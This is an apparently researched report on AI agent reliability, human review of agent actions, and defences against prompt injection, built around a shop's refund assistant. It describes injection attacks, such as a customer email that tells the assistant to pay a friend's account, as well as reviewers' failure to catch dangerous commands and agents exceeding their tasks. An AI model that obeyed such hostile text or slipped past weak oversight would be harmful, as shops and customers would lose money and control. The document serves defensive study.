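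Fixing the order of steps did not improve scores by itself. When Xu and colleagues asked a programming agent to turn the medical procedure into code, the code scored 8% to 12%, while agents that read the text scored 36% to 48%. ARTIC did better because it splits up steps that involve too much information or too many conditions, and tests the workflow against the original procedure on invented cases. With both features removed, it solved no medical cases.

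Compiling also lowered Qwen3-235B's score on warehouse inspections, from 80% with the text to 50% with the compiled workflow. The other two models scored exactly 50% with the workflow too. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the task's need for judgement, but Qwen3-235B evidently had enough judgement to do better when it worked from the text. A mistake in the workflow would explain why all three models got the same score, and would make the results more predictable but less accurate.

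### What still varies inside fixed steps

Code can guarantee that the classifier at step three of the refund workflow runs after the order lookup, but not that it gives the same complaint the same label each time. Suppose the model labels an ambiguous complaint "damaged" 70% of the time and "late" 30%. Two runs will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Every later step applies the shop's rules to whichever label it receives, so the customer's refund depends on that label.

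In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) measured how much variation remained after fixing the steps. Two small models each calculated expected losses on a set of loans and classified clauses in a contract. In the fixed version, the models followed four steps in order and could use only one tool at each step. Dhage ran each combination 100 times and counted the runs whose full record exactly matched the most common one.

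| Task and model | Agent in control | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and a schema for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixing the steps made the records less consistent on the contract task because each model wrote a plan in its own words before starting, and the comparison counted "load_document" and "Load Document" as different. The tools, their order and the final answers were nearly identical, and 97% to 100% of runs gave the correct answer in every version.

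Dhage then required the plan to fit a schema and recorded the standard form instead of the model's own wording, which removed this variation by design. Gemma took 41% to 47% longer than with no fixed steps, probably because it often had to rewrite its plan. The study shows that a measure of consistency can easily pick up differences that don't affect anyone.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) offers a way to decide which differences between results matter. Let π(y) be the properties of a result y that later steps use. Two results y and y′ are equivalent for the process if π(y) = π(y′). For a refund, π(y) might include the customer, order, amount and reason, but not the wording of an internal note.

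The model could use any method between two checkpoints. Its output remains provisional until code, a person or both have checked it against conditions set before the run. A shop, for example, shouldn't let its assistant email a customer before that check, because the shop can't take the email back.

Runs that pass the check can still give different results. The check accepts both "damaged" and "late" as labels, so two customers with the same complaint could get different refunds. Mandl and colleagues regard this as a lack of robustness rather than a failure of control. They suggest replacing more of the model's decisions with rules, comparing several runs, or adding human review when the stakes are high. Their paper contains no measurements, so it doesn't establish how much any of these would help.

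### Coding agents after Agentless

A well-known early success for fixed steps was in programming. *Agentless* (2024) described a bug-fixing system that did not let the model choose tools or plan its own work. The system narrowed down the files and functions probably at fault, had the model write several possible fixes, and chose one by tests and a majority vote. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it fixed 27.33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, at 34 cents each. It outperformed the other open-source systems of the time, many of which let the model plan its own work.

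That result reflected how badly the models of 2024 planned long tasks. A year later, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) described coding agents that choose which tools to use and in what order, run the code and revise their work. Claude Code and Codex, two of today's leading coding agents, work this way. Such agents are also convenient for developers, who can redirect them in plain language but have to reprogram a fixed workflow whenever the process changes (*Agentic Software Engineering*, 2025).

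These agents can succeed without behaving predictably. A programmer can run the tests, discard a bad attempt and ask for another, so one successful attempt is often enough, which is closer to pass@k than to pass^k. The COBOL results fit this pattern: model control produced more translations that passed every test, and a team could keep those and retry the rest. An assistant that pays refunds for a shop needs to be right the first time, because the shop can't pay a customer several refunds and then choose the correct one.

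### When a fixed order helps

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) provide some of the best evidence on when order matters, because they compared three kinds of customer service. They turned each company's policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent replied to each message, a second model found the customer's place in the graph and told the agent what to do next. The agent and the second model were both GPT-5.4. The agent could ignore the advice, so this method is looser than a workflow.

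| Type of service | Policy requirements that depend on order | Correct in all four runs, without guidance | Correct in all four runs, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% |

Telecom support involves long sequences in which the agent diagnoses a fault, gives an instruction and checks whether it worked. Guidance more than tripled repeated success there but made almost no difference in retail. It also helped in airline support, where few rules depend on order, so order isn't the whole explanation. The guide also included reminders to do things that matter whenever they happen, such as confirming that a customer is eligible.

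Giving the agent the graph as text left repeated success at 5.3% on telecom tasks that required a change to the account, whereas the full system reached 68.4%. In retail, the text made the agent less reliable. Kang and colleagues also gave the second model the original policy instead of the graph, and telecom performance was about half as good. The improvement therefore depended on something outside the agent tracking the agent's position in the graph. The guide cost about 40 cents per conversation, or about 1% of a 35-dollar refund.

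A fixed sequence is most useful when the steps are known in advance, the agent tends to skip them, repeat them or do them out of order, and software can tell from reliable records which step comes next. Identifying the customer, fetching the order and paying only once all meet these conditions. The strongest models may need less help with such steps, but the COBOL experiment suggests that a fixed sequence can still make the work much cheaper.

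A workflow with fixed steps can still go wrong when it has to decide whether a lamp arrived damaged or simply disappointed its owner. If the model makes that decision, it can mislabel the case even though the steps run in the right order. If a programmer replaces the decision with a crude rule, any mistake in the rule affects every similar customer in the same way.

A shop can find out which problem it has by running a few hundred past complaints through the workflow ten times each, with payments switched off. If the proposed refund changes from run to run, the model's decision is unstable, and the shop could clarify the labels or send those complaints to a clerk. If the refund is wrong in the same way every time, the shop should check the rule before the model.

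## Whether people who review actions stop the harmful ones

Sending a doubtful refund to a clerk protects the shop only if the clerk notices the problem and refuses the refund. Sohail and Haider's contracts rely on this kind of review at the confirmation step, as does the approver role described by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Even Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user when its classifier keeps blocking actions. Most of the direct evidence on how well people supervise AI agents dates from 2026.

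### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest experiment is Anthropic's, published in August 2026 when the company announced auto mode as the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

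Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They were therefore little help with the commands the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands also looked harmless to people.

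Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to approve things from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

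### How far the result carries

The testers were paid to try out a tool on an invented project, so they may have read commands less carefully than a programmer whose own work could be deleted. Some may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, but the results don't show how strong either effect was.

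The study also covers only one kind of prompt, a command in a programming tool. Priya doesn't need to know programming to see that a 350-dollar refund is wrong for a 42-dollar lamp.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers, and either could have caught all 1,053 commands by blocking everything. Indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the 89%, because the classifier rarely blocked harmless actions in Anthropic's March test. But clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for it to recognize, and it missed a larger share of the real cases in that test, 17%.

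Anthropic was again testing its own product, but the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that modest flaws in the study's design would probably not reverse it. The study is good evidence that people approving a stream of commands miss most of the dangerous ones, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how many Priya would miss.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

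In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them without reading.

Approval rates alone cannot show which reviews were right. Suppose Priya reviews 1,000 refunds, 30 of which are wrong, and rejects 30. Her approval rate is 97% whether she rejects exactly the wrong ones or picks 30 at random, in which case she will stop about one of the wrong ones.

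One possible reason for the gap is that a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Another is that commands are harder to read than plans, which usually describe their steps in ordinary sentences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports had both problems). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

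Rejecting a plan may also be more useful to the user than refusing a command, because it normally leads to a better plan, while refusing a command may only delay work the user wants done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. It also warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue.

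A plan also gives people more to disagree with. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they will object to at least one step of a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39). The gap could therefore appear even if people examined each step of a plan no more closely than a command. Many objections may be about how the software should work, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step.

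### Habituation and automation bias

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012), a security study that long predates AI agents, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen when installing a phone app. In a separate survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

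Users do not ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. This may be partly because Firefox could remember an exception for a site, so its users saw fewer repeats, but the two warnings also looked different. People clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fake websites, and about a quarter of Chrome's.

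Automation bias is a different problem: people accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong, or miss something because the system didn't point it out. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. If a shop adds a classifier and leaves the remaining refunds to Priya, she may check them less carefully, even though she has fewer to check.

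*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A clerk who has approved refunds for a year without working one out may no longer remember the policy well enough to spot a mistake.

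Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code could also explain the rise in approvals and the drop in comments. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so its data fit both habituation and justified trust.

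A laboratory study avoids that problem because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but did not meet a requirement. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. When they missed a defect, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

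Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had seen the agent visibly fail in the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly vigilance fades, but it suggests that one alarming mistake may not keep Priya alert for long.

### Fewer prompts

If people miss harmful actions mainly because they are prompted too often, prompting them less should improve their decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

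One group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so removing nearly half of the prompts did not improve the blocking rate.

This is a weak test of fatigue, because the first group spent only about two and a half minutes on its decisions, whereas the lowest refusal rates in Anthropic's study came after 50 prompts. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but might well appreciate.

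A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. But the result shows why "ask" can be a weaker limit than it sounds, since it postpones the decision and people often say yes when asked.

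### Better explanations

An approval prompt can also hide the reason an action is wrong. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks harmless, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers each saw one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

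| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

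For report.csv, the reviewer read in the added sentence that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the instruction. The improvement over the plain log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Most of the benefit came from giving people the relevant facts.

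Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a clerk would normally see, which probably kept the volunteers alert. They still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones with the best display. Each review with that display took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the plain prompt. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would take Priya 55 minutes, so better explanations are practical only if the shop also asks her less often.

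Clearer displays can also give reviewers false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record of a web agent's steps. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they felt more confident about the errors they missed.

In an earlier part of the same research, an agent's log listed three items as added to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building the display from a record of what the agent's tools did, never from the agent's own account.

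### Plans and checkpoints

Reviewing a plan requires one decision instead of many, at a time when changing course is easy. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based kinds, but when one occurred, the people who had reviewed a plan weren't correspondingly better at stopping it. Reviewing the plan helped mainly by preventing such actions, so Priya would still need some protection against steps that depart from the plan.

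Another option is to pause at a few chosen points during the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) placed these pauses by weighing the time each check takes against the time lost if an early mistake spoils later steps. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. People could repair these mistakes by redoing steps, so the results are less relevant to a payment, where a check after the money has gone is too late.

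Risk-based prompts would interrupt the user only for actions that seem dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as the only approach that promises both low fatigue and high security, but found no product using it. The nearest test among these studies is Yan's second group, in which a model decided which actions people saw. Its results give no reason to expect that risk-based selection alone would improve people's decisions.

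### What defenders of human control can reply

Anthropic's study weakens the case for frequently asking people to approve commands, but people can control an agent in other ways. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published a month before the study, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that an approval button provides oversight in name only unless users understand the agent, can see what it is doing and can change its course. They want people to set limits before the work begins, watch for important failures and examine the record afterwards. They also want companies to give reviewers enough time and authority.

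The testers in Anthropic's study had little of this kind of control. They answered prompts on a project they hadn't chosen, and the study measured only whether they refused one command, not how well they would have set the agent's permissions or judged its finished work.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) provides some direct evidence that supervision helps. People watching an agent use websites avoided more of the sites' manipulative designs, often by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. But some of them missed actions because they were dividing their attention between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

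The defenders' reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that the alternatives reliably catch dangerous actions. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had the code, the requirements and as much control as they wanted, and still missed most of the hidden defects.

Willison agreed with Anthropic that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Bringing back the prompts would stop few of the commands that auto mode missed, since the testers refused only six of those 116. Willison instead looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

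### Designs the evidence favours

The evidence favours asking people to approve as few actions as possible. If the shop caps refunds at 50 dollars, code should refuse larger ones without asking Priya. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions by itself, and unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of test runs for one agent, with a small loss of useful work. For actions that no fixed rule covers, a classifier is a better first check than repeatedly asking a person for approval, at least in programming.

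Priya should focus on the few decisions that need her judgement and would be costly to get wrong. For each one, the screen should show the exact amount and recipient, the customer's original request and any earlier refunds, all taken from the shop's records. She could also review the assistant's plan for an unusual case, provided that code then stops the assistant from departing from it.

An "always allow" button should allow only a narrow set of actions. In a survey before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used such buttons just to dismiss prompts. The experiment tested a system that limits each permission to a defined boundary, so a hasty click grants less. For example, Priya might permanently approve refunds under 20 dollars for broken bulbs without approving every refund the assistant proposes.

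The shop should also measure how well its reviewers do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known bad actions among the real ones to see how many the reviewer catches. Telling reviewers their results may also help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, although practice could explain some of the gain. The shop could put a $350 refund for a $35 lamp into Priya's queue about once a week, with the payment disabled. If she approves most of these test refunds, the shop needs a stricter limit in its code, whatever her overall approval rate is.

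## Whether the limits hold against hostile text and overreaching agents

An oversized refund planted in Priya's queue tests whether she notices a mistake. But the shop's assistant also reads emails from strangers, some of whom may want it to do things the shop would refuse. They can study the shop's limits and keep trying until something works, so a limit that catches most honest mistakes may not stop them. Agents also sometimes go beyond their tasks even when nobody has tried to mislead them.

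### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection redirects a model by hiding instructions in content it reads. Suppose a customer's email about a lamp includes text addressed to the shop's assistant, asking it to send money to a friend's account. The model processes the shop's instructions and then the email as one sequence of tokens. If it follows the email's instructions, it may propose a refund with a real order number, an amount of 45 dollars and a correctly formatted account number. The schema accepts the call because every field has the right type.

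In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text. Language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

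The shop therefore needs a check on the values in each call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, is authorized. Developers can add that check, but those who assume the schema already provides it will leave a gap.

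Mellafe Zuvic's check, ScopeGate, compares each call with lists of approved values and a spending ceiling, and refuses anything it can't match. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain's default code changed the payout account without the shop's authorization. ScopeGate refused the identical call because the new account wasn't on the approved list. It also refused all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was told the reason for each refusal and could try again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten harmless calls. These tests were small and run by the system's developer. ScopeGate can refuse such calls even when hostile text changes the account number the model proposes, because the model can't edit the approved list.

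### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone has steered into misusing its authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

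The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argued that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. He recommended capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user didn't have.

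The refund assistant has the same problem, since it combines a customer's request with the shop's authority to pay. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads Maria's email, it should be able to do only what Maria could, such as ask for a refund on her own order. It shouldn't be able to look up another customer or choose a new account for the money.

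This rule limits who can be harmed, but it doesn't determine whether Maria's request is justified. It also wouldn't have prevented the two changes to the wrong client's records in Sohail and Haider's trial, because the user had permission to change either record.

### Patterns that change the interface

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that a model may follow hostile text, and they design the system to limit the damage if it does. They describe six approaches meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions once an agent has read it.

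| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text may still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Lead it to pick the wrong item on the list | It can't help with requests nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email | The plan can't adapt to what the agent finds |
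| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | The task has to divide into separate pieces |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | Falsify the information the second model returns | The planner has to work with values it can't read |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives | Change the data that passes through the program | The program has to provide for every case in advance |
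| Context minimization | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Affect the request the model makes before the removal | The reply can't use details from the message |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. With the action selector, the software compares each message with a list of requests that an honest customer might make, and carries out the closest one. A customer with an unusual but reasonable request gets a refusal. The researchers describe such drawbacks but do not measure them.

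A fixed plan works best when the assistant can choose its steps before it reads text that might be hostile. For example, an assistant asked to email today's calendar to the user's boss can plan both steps before it opens the calendar. Hostile text in a calendar entry could then change the email's contents but not its recipient. If the user instead asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, it can't make a useful plan until it has read the email.

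Refunds fall in between. In the shop's workflow, the model only labels the complaint and code makes any payment, so an email can affect which branch the code takes but can't add a payment to a friend. The customer can still get a refund by falsely claiming that the lamp arrived broken, but that was possible before the shop had an assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that collects invoices. The agent might count a hostile file as an invoice, but the file's author could have achieved the same thing by sending a fake invoice.

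### How CaMeL tracks data

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, protects the choice of actions but not the information those actions use. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, protects both. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works.

Suppose Priya writes, "Send Maria Lopez the receipt she asked for, to the address in her last email." A privileged model receives only this sentence and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Maria's email, uses a second model, which has no tools, to extract the order number and the address, then fetches the receipt and sends it. The privileged model never receives the email or anything extracted from it, so hostile text in the email can't add a step to the program.

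The hostile text could still lead the second model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags on the address, and on anything the program derives from it, show that it came from a customer's email. Before the program sends the receipt, the interpreter applies the shop's policy. If the policy allows only addresses in the shop's customer records, CaMeL either blocks a receipt to any other address or prompts Priya to approve it.

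None of these checks depends on recognizing an attack. Willison considers this essential, because a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails against someone who keeps looking for the other 1%.

But someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, and also that users may tire of approval requests. If Priya approves every unfamiliar address without checking it, the tags don't protect the shop.

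### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 professional tasks, giving every agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the rate fell by 13.4 points.

Part of CaMeL's disadvantage is that its planner has to write code for tool output it hasn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. A detailed output schema is therefore more valuable in this design than in an ordinary agent, because it is the planner's only information about the output's structure.

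In a separate set of simulated attacks, 12.9% succeeded on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks succeeded because protecting each agent separately does not protect the messages between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a second channel that lets agents pass outside data to each other separately from instructions. No attack succeeded after that, and the change reduced performance on the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average.

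The models behind these averages differed widely. Without protection, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 36.1% of the time, against Claude Fable 5 1.5% of the time, and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore seemed least necessary for the models that lost the least from using it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. They cite a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

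These experiments ran CaMeL without its data policies, so they measure only part of the usefulness lost by using it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on the policy checks halved the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed. They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. They built a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that it tracks information correctly. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. This suggests that much of the lost usefulness comes from CaMeL's design, although the result covers only banking tasks.

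CaMeL's plan is also useful for preventing omissions, which a gate that only blocks actions cannot do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before any of it runs, so they can reject one that leaves out a required step. The shop could require

Always(refund paid ⇒ Eventually(customer told)).

The checker converts the program into a diagram of its possible states and looks for a path on which the shop pays a refund but never emails the customer. If it finds one, it returns the path to the model, which can repair the plan. The checker can't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for every possibility and sometimes rejects a safe plan. It can ensure that the plan includes sending the email, but not that the email arrives.

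A fixed plan is hardest to use when the agent acts through a screen that keeps changing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the idea by having the privileged model write a plan with branches and loops before it sees the screen. A second model then describes the screen, and its descriptions determine which branch of the plan runs.

### Progent's privilege rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read outside text and choose its next step as usual, but restricts the tool calls it can make. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules that allow the tools and values the task requires. For Priya's request to refund a lamp, the rules might allow a refund only to Maria Lopez, for the lamp order, and for no more than 42 dollars. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow.

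The agent may discover during the task that it needs something else, such as the courier's records, so the model can propose new rules. A model that has read hostile text might propose bad ones. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old rules did not. If they wouldn't, Progent applies the change automatically. If they would, the change needs approval, as only 6% of changes did in the tests.

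On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both cases the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These tests approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. Given the evidence that people approve most of what they are shown, this is much more convincing than a test that assumes a careful reviewer. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion of permissions on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

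Mellafe Zuvic objects in principle to letting a model write its own permissions, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. Progent's solver partly addresses this objection by catching any attempt to widen the rules, but it can't check whether the expansion is justified or whether the original rules were too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises similar concerns and adds that Progent doesn't cover attacks that affect only what an agent writes. A hostile email might lead the assistant to give Maria false information about her rights without making any forbidden call. The shop could reduce the risk of corrupted rules by setting its most important limits by hand, which Progent allows, and letting the model write only narrower rules for each task.

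*SecureClaw* (2026) proposes a new system of the same name and compares it with both approaches on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59, but 20 more attacks succeeded against Progent than against SecureClaw. The comparison used adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, so a team that set them up for its own tools might get better results.

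Success on AgentDojo may also overstate how well defences work elsewhere. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that require the agent to adjust more as it goes. Every defence built on GPT-4o made it complete far fewer tasks. The best performer was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. It completed 53.4% of tasks, down from about 80% on AgentDojo, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. This matters less for a shop whose refunds follow a few familiar patterns than for a company whose agents do something different every day.

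### The Trajectory Labs test

Claude Code's auto mode instead uses models to scan incoming text and judge each action. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company, compared it with Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see the 72 scenarios beforehand. Each scenario contained hostile text that could lead to serious harm in real use, such as fraud or the loss of private data. The testers ran each scenario ten times.

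| Model | With automatic checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, but without it only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that figure covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist this kind of attack, but weak evidence about how much protection auto mode adds. The results for OpenAI's model better support automatic checks in general, because Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

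Even when all 720 attempts against a model fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, assuming the attempts are independent. Ten runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results, though, and if each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is about 4%.

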